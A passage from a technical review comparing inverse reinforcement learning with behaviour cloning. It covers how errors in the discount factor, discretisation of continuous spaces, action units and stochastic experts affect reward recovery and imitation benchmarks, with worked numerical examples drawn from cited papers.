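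In a simulation, the experimenter creates the expert by solving an MDP with a chosen γ, and can give the reward learner the same value. Recordings of a driver or an animal don't include γ. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of human discount rates vary widely, and that people may not discount exponentially. Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, note that reinforcement learning researchers usually set γ to 0.9 or more, while a short-sighted person might act as if it were 0.25. Methods with a finite horizon and no discounting need the expert's horizon instead, which the recordings don't include either.

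Giwa and Lee also show that using the conventional discount factor can lead IRL to the wrong policy. Their simulated expert had γ = 0.35 and preferred a nearby state with a reward of 1 to a more distant state with a reward of 10. Maximum-entropy IRL with γ = 0.9 learned a reward of −0.1 for the nearby state and 9.9 for the distant one, and the best policy for those rewards started with a different action from the expert's. A large enough reward for the nearby state would have reproduced the expert's choice even with γ = 0.9, so the error came partly from the algorithm.

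### Why a small error in γ can cause a large error in the reward

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate assume that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, as if it had unlimited recordings. The learner assumes a different discount factor from the expert's and returns some reward that reproduces the policy under its own assumptions. Skalse and Abate ask whether this reward must be close to the true one in STARC distance, which runs from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking).

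They prove that no guarantee below 0.5 is possible under these conditions:

- The two discount factors differ, by however little.
- The behavioural model predicts the same policy for any two rewards that differ by potential shaping with the model's own γ. Optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy experts all satisfy this.
- In at least one state, two actions lead to different probabilities for the next state.
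- States and actions are finite, and the learner may consider every possible reward function.

Two unrelated rewards would be about 0.5 apart. The theorem holds whichever discount factor the tester uses to compute the distance. In their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that under such conditions the learned reward isn't even guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one.

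They explain the cause with a three-state example. An agent can go from a start state to a final state directly or through a middle state. One reward function gives 1 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. A second does the same but also adds 900 for entering the middle state and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, the added amounts cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the direct route is better under both reward functions. With γ = 0.89, the added amounts come to 900 − 890 = 10, so the detour is better under the second.

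A smaller error in γ can still reverse the choice if the rewards are larger. With an error of 0.0001, rewards of a little over 10,000 would be enough. The theorem allows every reward function, so it always includes such a pair. Limiting the size of the rewards wouldn't help, because dividing every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

This is a worst-case result, and a learner won't necessarily return such a strange reward. When the delayed reward is the only unknown, as in the earlier example, a small error in the discount factor has a small effect. Assuming 0.89 instead of 0.9 raises the minimum only from 1.69 to 1.79. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate rewards might restore a guarantee. But the restricted set must still contain the true reward, and it may be hard to know which candidates are safe to exclude.

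They prove the same kind of sensitivity to any error in the transition probabilities. By contrast, a wrong β for a Boltzmann expert, or a wrong α for a maximum-causal-entropy expert, only rescales the learned reward, so even a large error does no harm as measured by STARC distance. A tester therefore has much more reason to worry about γ than about β or α.

### When a lower γ imitates better

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* seems to suggest the opposite. Xu and colleagues found that giving a reward learner the true γ often made it worse at imitation, which they attribute to overfitting. With a low γ, the learner looks only a few steps ahead and fewer policies can be optimal, so it has less freedom to fit chance patterns in a small dataset.

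Their theorem bounds the largest loss of value in any state, measured with the true reward and the true discount factor γ₀. If the learner uses γ̂ ≤ γ₀ and has N recorded state-action pairs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

[2R_max / (1 − γ̂)²] · √[log(|S||Π| / δ) / (2N)] + R_max(γ₀ − γ̂) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)]

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal with γ̂. The first term is the error from limited data, which grows with γ̂. The second is the error from planning over a shorter horizon than the expert, which falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀.

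The bound shows why an intermediate value might be best, but it is too loose to choose one. With γ₀ = 0.99, γ̂ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the second term alone is 90, while no policy can lose more than 100. The claim that |Π| grows with γ̂ also requires all candidate reward functions to agree on which action gives the highest immediate reward in each state. Without this restriction, every deterministic policy is already optimal for some reward function at γ̂ = 0.

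The experiments are therefore the stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues used four grid tasks with nine actions per state, a 10% chance of a random move and γ₀ = 0.99, and generated ten random versions of each.

| Task | Grid | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 by 10 | 1 in each of four goal cells |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 by 15 | 1 in each of six goal cells |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 by 10 | 3 or 1 in cells with an object, depending on its outer colour |
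| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 by 10 | Positive or negative, depending on the colours of nearby objects |

A learned policy's error count was the number of states in which its action differed from the expert's. When demonstrations were limited, the error count generally fell as γ̂ rose, reached a minimum and then increased sharply before γ̂ reached 0.99. The best γ̂ was below 0.99 in all four tasks, for every amount of data tested. The best γ̂ was high when data were very scarce, because looking ahead helped the learner guess actions in unseen states. It was lower with a moderate amount of data and rose again with more.

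With plenty of data, linear-programming IRL made few errors even at a very low discount factor γ̂. It matched the expert's actions step by step and gained little from looking ahead. In that setting, a reward learner behaves much like a behaviour cloner.

Xu and colleagues used cross-validation to choose γ̂ without the true reward. They put 80% of the recorded pairs in a training set and 20% in a validation set, and sampled 20 discount factors between 0 and γ₀. For each one, they learned a reward from the training set, computed its best policy and counted that policy's errors on the validation set. They then chose the discount factor with the fewest errors. Over all states, the resulting policies made almost as few errors as those from an oracle that trained on all the recordings and chose γ̂ by checking every state, and clearly fewer than policies learned with a discount factor of 0.99.

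Three features of the design limit the conclusion. The search used γ₀ as its upper limit, but someone with real recordings wouldn't know γ₀. The error count treats a different but equally good action as a mismatch, although the theorem is about lost value. The tests of maximum-entropy IRL varied a horizon of up to 20 steps instead of γ, and Xu and colleagues collected new demonstrations for each horizon. They kept the total number of demonstrated states constant, so shorter horizons came with more episodes and more random starting points. Better coverage of the grid may explain some of the advantage of short horizons.

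These findings are consistent with Skalse and Abate's, because Skalse and Abate measure the reward in the worst case, while Xu and colleagues measure the policy's actions in the original environment. In the delay example, the learner with γ = 0.8 predicted every recorded choice correctly even though its large reward was about twice the true one. Counting errors on those choices would therefore have ranked it equal to the learner with the true γ. A low γ can work well for imitation even when it makes it harder to find out what the expert wants.

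### Can behaviour reveal γ?

If the reward can be any function of state and action, the behaviour of one maximum-causal-entropy expert contains no information about γ, because the log-policy reward reproduces that behaviour with any discount factor below 1. Even when γ is known, the behaviour doesn't determine the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that the expert's soft value function v could be any function of the state, and that each choice of v gives a different reward that fits the behaviour.

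Data from two experts who share a reward but have different, known discount factors can remove the ambiguity in v. Suppose two softmax experts with α = 1 face the five-step delay and have no other choices while they wait. The large reward R and the immediate reward r are unknown, but waiting itself gives no reward. The log-odds that an expert waits are Rγ⁵ − r. The expert with γ = 0.9 waits 54.5% of the time, for log-odds of 0.181. The expert with γ = 0.8 waits 41.5% of the time, for log-odds of −0.345. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.526 = R × (0.9⁵ − 0.8⁵), so R = 2 and r = 1.

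Cao and colleagues prove a general version in which the reward is determined up to an added constant. The two experts' equations must rule out any other difference between possible rewards, which requires actions to have sufficiently varied effects on the next state. The experts can differ in their transition probabilities instead of their discount factors. A single expert can also be enough if there is a known deadline, because the expert's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. That result requires a known final reward, a reward that doesn't otherwise change over time, and conditions on which states the expert can reach and how much the actions vary.

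The discount factors also have to be far enough apart. In the example, an error of 0.05 in the difference between the log-odds changes R by 0.19. If the second expert had γ = 0.89 instead of 0.8, the same error would change R by 1.56. Cao and colleagues warn that such sensitivity matters in practice because the policies are always estimates.

Knowing both discount factors is a strong requirement. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors, such as doctors who differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. For maximum-causal-entropy experts, they show that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward fits all the experts, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may be wrong. In the delay example, a learner that assumes a discount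 factor of 0.7 for the less patient expert finds R = 1.24 and r = 0.55, which reproduce both experts' choices perfectly.

Data from additional experts can show that an assumed discount factor is wrong. Yao and colleagues found that with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors usually allowed any reward to fit. They developed two algorithms that estimate the discount factors and the shared reward together. Adding the discount factor to existing methods as another unknown can fail because linear-programming IRL may assign the same value to experts who behave differently, and the usual likelihood method may not reproduce the experts' policies. The computation needed for a grid search over discount factors also grows exponentially with the number of experts, so for linear-programming IRL they use Bayesian optimisation, which tries promising combinations first.

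Estimating γ from one expert requires restrictions on the reward. If the softmax expert with γ = 0.9 faces the same choice with delays of one, two and three steps, the log-odds of waiting are 0.8, 0.62 and 0.458. They fall by 0.18 and then by 0.162, and the ratio of the second drop to the first is 0.9, which is γ. This works only because the large reward is the same after every delay, since any γ would fit if it could vary.

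Giwa and Lee restrict the reward to a weighted sum of known features and use gradient steps to estimate the weights and γ together. On a five-by-five grid, their estimates of γ were generally within 0.02 of the true value when rewards were sparse and within 0.03 when they were dense. In one dense example with a true γ of 0.8, the estimate improved from 0.79 with 150 episodes to 0.80 with 240. These results are encouraging, but all the experts were simulated and discounted exponentially. The experiments don't show whether the method works for people, whose discounting may not fit any single γ.

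Another option is to assume that the expert maximises the long-run average reward per step. This removes γ from the problem, but only by assuming that the expert doesn't discount. It suits continuing tasks such as running a factory better than one-off choices. In the delay example, a single reward of 1 or 2 makes no difference to an average over an endless future, so we would learn nothing from the expert's choice. The reward also still isn't unique, because adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step leaves the long-run average unchanged for any bounded Φ.

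### Four ways to set γ in a test

| Treatment | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| True γ | How well the method works when this assumption is correct | Real recordings don't include it |
| Fixed wrong γ | The damage from one particular error | The result depends on the chosen error |
| Sweep over many values | How sensitive the method is to γ | Choosing the best value from test scores uses the test answers |
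| γ chosen on held-out data | What a user with only recordings could achieve | It needs spare demonstrations and many training runs |

Giving an algorithm the true γ is reasonable when testing whether it can recover a reward when its assumptions hold. It is less suitable for a comparison with behaviour cloning, because the reward learner might win because it was given a number that no real dataset contains. Using the true γ doesn't necessarily give the best imitation performance either, since Xu and colleagues got better results with lower values.

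A fixed wrong γ more closely resembles a user adopting a conventional value such as 0.99. Testing only one wrong value can still mislead, because that value may happen to reduce overfitting. Testing values above and below the true γ is more informative, and a sweep is better still. The experimenter should then report the whole curve, because picking its lowest point would tune the reward learner's γ on the test data.

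When comparing how well the models imitate the expert, choosing γ on held-out demonstrations seems the fairest main treatment. The cloner can use the same data to choose its own settings, such as network size. The experimenter should fix the range of candidate values without looking at the true γ, and should hold out whole episodes, since neighbouring steps within an episode are often nearly identical. With 20 candidate values, the reward learner trains 20 times, so its reported computing time should include all 20 runs.

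Held-out data can't replace the true γ when the aim is to recover the reward. Cross-validation selects a γ that predicts actions well, but the reward learned with it may be far from the true one, as the delay example shows. In a simulation, the experimenter can measure this by learning the reward once with the true γ and once with the γ chosen on held-out data, then comparing each result with the true reward. If only the reward learned with the true γ comes close, the method needs information that users won't have to recover the reward.

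The γ used to score policies is chosen separately from the γ the learner plans with. Xu and colleagues define every policy's loss using the expert's true reward and discount factor, even if the learner planned with a lower one. This puts all policies on the same scale, including a cloned policy that never used a discount factor.

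## Can models for countable and uncountable state spaces be compared?

A state space is finite if a complete list of its states ends, like the list of the six cells in the corridor. It is countably infinite if someone could number all its states 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the list would never end, as with the possible lengths of a queue with no upper limit. It is uncountable if no such list could include every state, as when a state is the exact position of a robot arm.

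In practice, it matters more whether a method stores a separate value for every state or generalises from some states to others. A table fails for the queue because it would need infinitely many rows. It also fails for some finite spaces, such as greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 brightness levels, which have 256⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible states. In a continuous space, an exact state almost never recurs. If starting positions come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the chance of starting exactly where a recording started is zero. A tabular cloner that picks at random in unrecorded states would therefore act at random almost all the time.

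The size of the action space is a separate matter:

| | A few actions | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states | Stepping left or right in the corridor | Setting a price for one of five products |
| Continuous states | Pushing a car forwards, backwards or not at all | Setting the force in each joint of a robot arm |

When there are only a few actions, behaviour cloning is classification, and action match and log-loss work for any number of states. With continuous actions, cloning becomes regression or density estimation, and the sum over actions in the softmax models becomes an integral. With continuous states, a reward learner's solver usually has to approximate.

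### Cutting the state space into cells

Experimenters usually apply a tabular method to a continuous problem by dividing each axis into intervals and treating each resulting cell as one state. Ten intervals on each of six axes make a million cells, and halving the width of the intervals multiplies that number by 64. A thousand recordings of 100 steps each visit at most 100,000 cells, so a tabular cloner has no data in at least 90% of the million cells. Planning also becomes slow, as Sanghvi and colleagues found with only 10,000 states.

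Merging states can also break the Markov property. Suppose a cart moves 0.3 metres per step through cells 1 metre wide. The cart always leaves a cell three or four steps after entering it. But a transition table fitted to the cells omits the cart's position within the cell, so it uses the average rate, a 30% chance of leaving at every step. The table therefore implies a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that the cart is still in the same cell after four steps, when the true probability is zero.

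A reward learner that plans with this table uses the wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate's results show that even a small error of this kind removes any useful worst-case guarantee on the learned reward. A cloner doesn't use the table, but it also loses information. If the expert starts braking halfway across a cell and spends equal time in each half, no rule based on cells alone can match more than half of the expert's actions there.

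The grid can favour either model. If the experimenter also computes the expert's policy on the grid, the transition table is exactly right, which gives the reward learner an advantage it wouldn't have on real recordings. A neural-network cloner that receives the exact position has better information than a reward learner that receives only the cell. Giving both models only cell numbers removes that difference, but it also stops the cloner from generalising between neighbouring cells. The reward learner can still generalise through its features and planning.

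A fairer test computes the expert policy in the original continuous problem and runs both learned policies there. It also repeats the comparison with finer cells and includes a cloner that uses the exact state, since a cloner has no need for a grid. If the ranking changes with the cell width, it mostly reflects the choice of grid.

### Running a continuous method on a finite problem

The opposite approach is to run a method built for continuous spaces on a finite problem, where the experimenter can compute the best policy exactly. The result depends on how the experimenter describes the states. If every state has its own input unit, a linear model is equivalent to a table, so the method can't generalise across states. If the inputs are a grid cell's coordinates, the model tends to treat nearby cells alike, which helps in open space but hurts when a wall separates two neighbouring cells.

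Features can rule out every informative reward. Suppose each action has one feature, equal to 0 or 1, and the reward is θ times that feature. In one state the expert prefers an action with feature 1 to an action with feature 0, which requires θ ≥ 0. In another state the expert makes the opposite choice, which requires θ ≤ 0. If episodes last one step, only θ = 0 fits both choices, so the learned reward is zero everywhere. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli prove a general version of this for longer episodes in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*. A cloner with a separate entry for each state would copy both choices. Tabular problems avoid the issue, and Piot, Geist and Pietquin chose them for their comparison.

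### Probabilities and densities

With continuous actions, a model usually gives every exact action a probability of zero, so its log-loss has to use a density, which is a probability per unit of action. The log-loss therefore depends on the unit used to measure actions.

Suppose the expert moves a robot's hand sideways, and a model predicts a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, centred on the distance the expert chose. The density at that distance is 3.99 per metre, which gives a log-loss of −1.38. In centimetres, the same prediction has a density of 0.0399 per centimetre and a log-loss of 3.22. The change of units raises the log-loss by log 100, or about 4.6, and would raise it by 27.6 with six action dimensions converted the same way.

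Suppose another model divides the distances into bins 5 centimetres wide and gives the expert's bin a probability of 0.25. Its log-loss is 1.39 whichever unit of distance is used. The density model therefore seems better in metres and worse in centimetres, although neither model has changed.

The two models can be compared by scoring both on the same bins. The density model's probability for a bin is the area under its curve over that bin. For the 5-centimetre bin centred on the expert's choice, that area is 0.197, which gives a log-loss of 1.62, so the binned model scores better. The tester should choose the bins in advance and try several widths, because very wide bins give every model a good score.

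Units can also affect training. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define entropy relative to a reference measure, such as a count for finite action sets, or length or volume for continuous ones. Switching from metres to centimetres adds α log 100 per step to the entropy bonus for each action dimension. If every episode has the same length, this addition is the same for every policy and has no effect. If the expert can end an episode early, the addition acts as a reward for continuing, so the reward learner may infer a different reward from the same recordings.

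Action match has a more basic problem, which is that it counts even a tiny error as a mismatch. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a deterministic expert whose action varies smoothly with a state between 0 and 1. From n exact examples, a learner can get the action right to within about 1/n, but its expected mismatch rate can still be 100%, however large n is. Squared Hellinger distance has the same defect for deterministic policies, since any difference in an action, however small, produces a different trajectory. A tester can measure the average distance between actions instead, but that score also depends on the units and on how the tester weights one joint against another.

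### Binned actions as a way to learn

Some robot-control models use bins for learning as well as scoring. They divide each action dimension into bins so that a network designed to predict words can predict movements. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analyse what this costs. For a stochastic expert, episodes of H steps and n demonstrations, the performance gap is at most of order

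H · √(log|Π| / n) + H² · ε

Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies and ε is the average distance between the expert's action and the action that represents its bin. More demonstrations shrink only the first term. The bound assumes that the effects of a disturbance die away over time and that small changes in the state change the policy's action probabilities only slightly. Cao and Xie also prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from binned recordings has an error of at least order H·ε.

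How the bins are made also matters. Ordinary bins keep every action within a fixed distance of its representative. A learned coding scheme may do this only on average over the expert's data, in which case two nearly identical actions can get very different representatives. Cao and Xie construct a case with a deterministic expert in which the average error is tiny but the policy loses a constant share of the possible reward.

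### What theory promises reward learners

In Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, both states and actions are continuous. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct" and describes a guarantee that an error is small with high probability. The method looks for a cost c, which is a reward with its sign reversed, and a function u that estimates the lowest total cost achievable from each state. They have to satisfy

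c(x, a) + γE[u(x′)] − u(x) ≥ −ε, for every state x and action a

The left side measures how much worse an action is than the best one. Its discounted total along the expert's path must also be at most ε on average. There are infinitely many such conditions, so the method checks a random sample of them and solves a linear program. Another condition excludes constant costs, which would fit any expert.

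The guarantee assumes that:

- states and actions lie in bounded regions, and costs and transitions change gradually across them;
- the expert is optimal, and the discount factor is known;
- c and u are weighted sums of chosen functions;
- a simulator can return a next state for any state and action.

Then, with high probability, the expert's total cost under the recovered c exceeds the lowest possible total by at most (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) times the remaining slack. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 101, so a slack of 0.01 allows an excess of about 1. The guarantee doesn't imply that c is close to the expert's true cost function.

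The number of state-action pairs to check grows exponentially with the combined number of state and action dimensions. With six state dimensions and two action dimensions, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of pairs by roughly 2⁸, or 256. The required number of demonstrations depends instead on how many functions make up c, so in these bounds, adding dimensions mainly increases the number of simulator calls. Kamoutsi and colleagues tested the method with one state dimension and one action dimension, where it needed far fewer samples than the bounds suggest. The test doesn't show how the method would perform on a system with more dimensions, such as a robot arm.

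Lazzati and colleagues obtain a more favourable result by requiring less. They assume a linear MDP, in which the reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in d known features, and the learner can explore the environment. Even so, finding every reward that makes the expert optimal can require a number of expert samples proportional to the number of states, and in a continuous space no finite number is enough. This holds even when the expert is deterministic and the learner can query the expert's action in any state.

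They therefore replace the yes-or-no question of whether a reward fits with a graded one:

incompatibility of r = best possible return under r − expert's return under r

In one example, an expert eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. The true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. A reward function that gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and −1 to the soup has an incompatibility of 0.01. One that gives 1 to the soup and −1 to the other two has an incompatibility of 2. The CATY-IRL algorithm estimates the incompatibility of candidate reward functions, and the amount of exploration it needs doesn't depend on the number of states.

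However, a reward function that assigns 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup also scores 0.01, although this expert hates soup. The score measures only how well the muffin choice fits, so it can't replace a distance between rewards.

### How small errors grow in continuous control

Both guarantees for reward learners depend on a simulator or on exploration. Simchowitz and colleagues study problems with continuous states and actions where the learner has neither, only expert recordings. Their systems look easy to control because the expert is deterministic and smooth and the systems are stable, meaning the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially whether the expert is in control or nobody acts.

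The proof uses two systems that recordings can't tell apart. Each has two coordinates, x and y, and the expert can push on both. With the parameter value from the experiments, x changes as follows:

System 1: next x = 1.125x + 0.1875y + push

System 2: next x = −0.969x + 0.1875y + push

In both systems, the expert's push on x cancels the right-hand side, so x becomes 0. The push is −1.125x − 0.1875y in system 1 and 0.969x − 0.1875y in system 2. Near the origin, the recordings contain only states with x = 0, where both pushes equal −0.1875y. The learner can copy this response to y, but the recordings don't show how to respond to x.

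System 1 is stable without any pushes because y pulls x back. Copying the expert's −0.1875y cancels that pull, so the learner must replace it with the right response to x. The table shows the factor by which a small error in x grows or shrinks at each step.

| Learner's response to x | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.125 | 0.969 |
| Same as expert 1 | 0 | 2.094 |
| Same as expert 2 | 2.094 | 0 |
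| Best compromise, −0.078x | 1.047 | 1.047 |

Every fixed response makes errors grow in at least one system. Copying the wrong expert multiplies an error by about 1,600 in ten steps, and even the best compromise multiplies it by nearly 100 in 100 steps. The initial error comes from another region, where the expert's action is a complicated function that the learner can only approximate. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but wouldn't imitate the expert.

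The full theorem covers policies that are smooth, depend only on the current state, and have either no randomness or the same random noise in every state. For a family of such problems, the error on the expert's own states can be as low as some εₙ, which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. But whatever the learning method, on at least one problem in the family the error when the policy acts is at least of order

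min(1.05^H · εₙ, a constant)

The constant depends on how smooth the policy is. With H as the number of steps, 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. If the system can be unstable when nobody acts and the state has enough dimensions, a similar result with 2^H holds for every kind of policy.

The theorem limits inverse reinforcement learning as much as cloning, because it restricts the final policy and not how the learner found it. A reward learner that never interacts with the environment and returns a policy of this kind has the same worst case. Even knowing the true cost wouldn't help, since the cost is the same throughout the family.

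A learner that knew the dynamics, and so knew it was in system 1, could limit its errors by considering only policies that keep system 1 stable. A reward learner with a simulator could therefore beat a cloner by an exponentially large margin, but the same information might help a method that never infers a reward just as much.

### Action chunks and diffusion policies

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained several cloning methods on a four-dimensional version of system 1, using 8,192 recordings. They ran the policies for up to 32 steps and measured the largest deviation in x, which the expert keeps at zero. For ordinary cloning with a small network and squared error, this deviation grew during training, even as the error on held-out recordings fell. The deviation also grew quickly with episode length.

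Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better. They improved further when they produced several actions at a time (action chunking). With chunks of four or eight actions, the errors no longer grew exponentially. Within a chunk the policy doesn't react to the state, so the system's own stability can shrink the error.

Random actions scored better than all the learned policies. They don't imitate the expert at all, but they also don't disturb the system's natural stability, so the result is stronger evidence about the score than about random actions. The experiment also used a system built to be difficult, so the size of the differences may not carry over to ordinary robots.

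A follow-up paper, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025), proves a guarantee for chunking when the system is stable with nobody acting and the chunks are long enough. The squared error along the whole trajectory is then at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's states, however long the episode. The guarantee requires the policy to carry out each chunk without reacting, so predicting several actions and using only the first isn't enough. In a simulation of a robot hanging up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate.

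For systems that may be unstable, Zhang and colleagues change the recordings instead. They add random noise to the expert's movements in some of the demonstrations, but record the action the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small errors, which the two-system example lacked. A comparison should give such recordings to both models or to neither, and it should report chunk lengths, because either choice could determine which model performs better.

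### What a discrete benchmark can't show

Foster and colleagues show that a log-loss cloner's gap grows at most linearly with episode length. This guarantee relies on learning the expert's exact actions, which is possible in a gridworld, but it doesn't carry over to a deterministic expert with continuous actions. A cloner that stays accurate over long episodes in a gridworld may therefore fail to control a robot. Similarly, a cloner and a reward learner that tie in a gridworld may not tie on a robot, especially if the reward learner has a simulator.

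A finer grid may not help much. If errors grow by a factor of 1.047 per step, halving the initial error delays any given deviation by only about 15 steps. Halving the error by halving the cell width would take 64 times as many cells on a grid with six axes.

The lower bound concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that cloning usually fails in continuous control. Foster and colleagues' cloner, for example, performed well on longer episodes with the walking robot. Zhang and colleagues point out that many robot arms have a low-level controller that tracks the requested position, which makes the system stable and suitable for chunking. The practical test is to run both models on the continuous task at several episode lengths and report each model's performance gap at each length. If one model's gap grows much faster, results from short episodes shouldn't be used to choose between them.

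## Does it matter whether the expert acts deterministically or at random?

Recordings often contain different actions in what looks like the same state. Suppose a driver reaches the same fork every morning and goes left on 70% of days and right on 30%. At least five explanations fit these counts:

- The driver really does choose at random, perhaps to stay unpredictable.
- The two roads are equally good, and the driver has no reason to be consistent.
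- The left road is better, and going right is a mistake.
- The recordings come from two drivers, one who always goes left and one who always goes right.
- The driver listens to traffic reports, which the recordings leave out.

What counts as a good model depends on which explanation is true. When the roads are equally good, a model can match the expert's return without matching the expert's choices. Viano and colleagues built a simulated task with so many ties that the number of optimal policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Their method, OVI, approached the expert's return with far fewer samples than DAgger. But OVI's trajectories stayed the same distance from the expert's, while DAgger's trajectories got closer.

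Ties can also mislead a softmax reward learner. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that an ordinary MDP can have several optimal policies, but adding a regulariser such as an entropy bonus leaves only one. If two roads are equally good, that policy takes each half the time. If a driver goes left 70% of the time out of habit, a learner with α = 1 infers that the left road is worth log(7/3), or about 0.85, more.

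A model trained on pooled recordings can mix different drivers' choices over several steps. Suppose the roads rejoin before a second fork, where each of the two drivers makes the same choice again. A model whose only input is the current fork, and which goes left with probability 0.7 each time, will go left at one fork and right at the other on 42% of trips, which neither driver ever does. Yet no model with the same input can achieve a lower log-loss. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends running the full task as well as measuring validation loss, because demonstrations may contain errors and a mixture of operators' styles.

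A model that copies the expert's action probabilities perfectly can still fail if the expert has information the model lacks. Suppose there is a jam on the left road on 30% of days, and the driver, who hears about it on the radio, goes right on exactly those days. A model without the radio that goes left at random 70% of the time hits the jam on 21% of days and makes a needless detour on another 21%. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) derives a separate bound on the loss for cases where the episode so far contains everything the expert knew. In such cases, a model may do better if it receives the history as well as the current state.

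### The score chooses the winner

At the fork alone, a model that always goes left matches the driver on 70% of days. A model with the exact probabilities, if it samples its actions, matches on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of days. But the always-left model has infinite log-loss, because it gives zero probability to going right. The exact model's log-loss is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.61, the lowest possible.

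If a model samples its actions and goes left with probability q, its action match is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1, while its log-loss is lowest at q = 0.7.

| Model's probability of going left | Action match when sampling | Log-loss | Squared Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | Infinite | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.04 |

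The exact model would also reach 70% if the tester took its most probable action, but then it would behave like the always-left model. Setting a minimum probability for each action makes the always-left model's log-loss finite, but the result depends heavily on the minimum chosen. A minimum of 0.01 gives a log-loss of 1.39, and 0.001 gives 2.07.

The correct ranking depends on the purpose. If going right is a mistake that lowers the reward by 1, the always-left model averages 0.3 more reward per day than the driver, while the exact model copies the driver's mistakes. For a traffic simulation that has to reproduce how many cars use each road, the exact model is the better choice.

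### When a reward learner expects the wrong kind of expert

Now suppose the driver always goes left, and a softmax learner with α = 1 tries to find d, the amount by which the left road's reward exceeds the right road's. The predicted probability of going left is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), so the log-loss is

log(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The loss is 0.31 at d = 1, 0.007 at d = 5 and 0.00005 at d = 10. It keeps falling as d grows, so no finite reward fits best. In practice, the learned reward depends on when training stops.

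More complicated tasks have the same problem. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues show in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that every reward that fits a maximum-causal-entropy expert equals α log π(a | s) plus a potential-shaping term. If the potential is bounded, the difference between two actions' rewards goes to infinity as one action's probability goes to zero.

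A penalty on large rewards prevents this. Adding (c/2)d² to the average log-loss gives d = 3.4 for c = 0.01 and d = 5.2 for c = 0.001. The penalty then determines how strongly the driver seems to prefer the left road, however many recordings there are. With c = 0.01, the model also predicts that the driver goes right about 3% of the time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead put a fixed limit on the length of the weight vector, but that limit also has to be chosen.

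The overall scale of the rewards doesn't matter for ranking policies, but their relative sizes do. Suppose the left road is better by 1 at the first fork and by 10 at the second. A Boltzmann expert with β = 1 goes left 73% of the time at the first fork and 99.995% at the second, so the frequencies show which choice matters more. A deterministic expert always goes left at both, so its choices don't show which matters more.

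The opposite problem occurs when the learner assumes an optimal expert but the recorded expert varies its actions in the same state. An optimal expert does this only when the actions are equally good, so the learner must infer that a driver who takes the left road 70% of the time and the right road 30% values both equally. If the left road is actually better, every reward that fits this assumption misses the difference. If the expert sometimes takes every action in every state, as a Boltzmann expert does, a reward fits only if it makes every policy optimal, and such a reward is as uninformative as zero everywhere. An experimenter can keep only the most common action in each state, which recovers the preference for the left road but discards its strength.

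For this reason, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes exact optimality as too restrictive for behavioural data. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. The Boltzmann model is more robust. With unlimited data, it still yields a reward with the right optimal policies if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. That result doesn't cover deterministic experts, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat actions the expert never takes as if they were rare.

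Some mistakes follow a pattern that the Boltzmann model can't represent. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond that range. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann expert infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. In the paper's simulations, always assuming a Boltzmann expert with β = 10 hurt reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did when the learner modeled it correctly. Some kinds of irrationality even made the reward easier to infer.

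### Cloning a deterministic expert over long episodes

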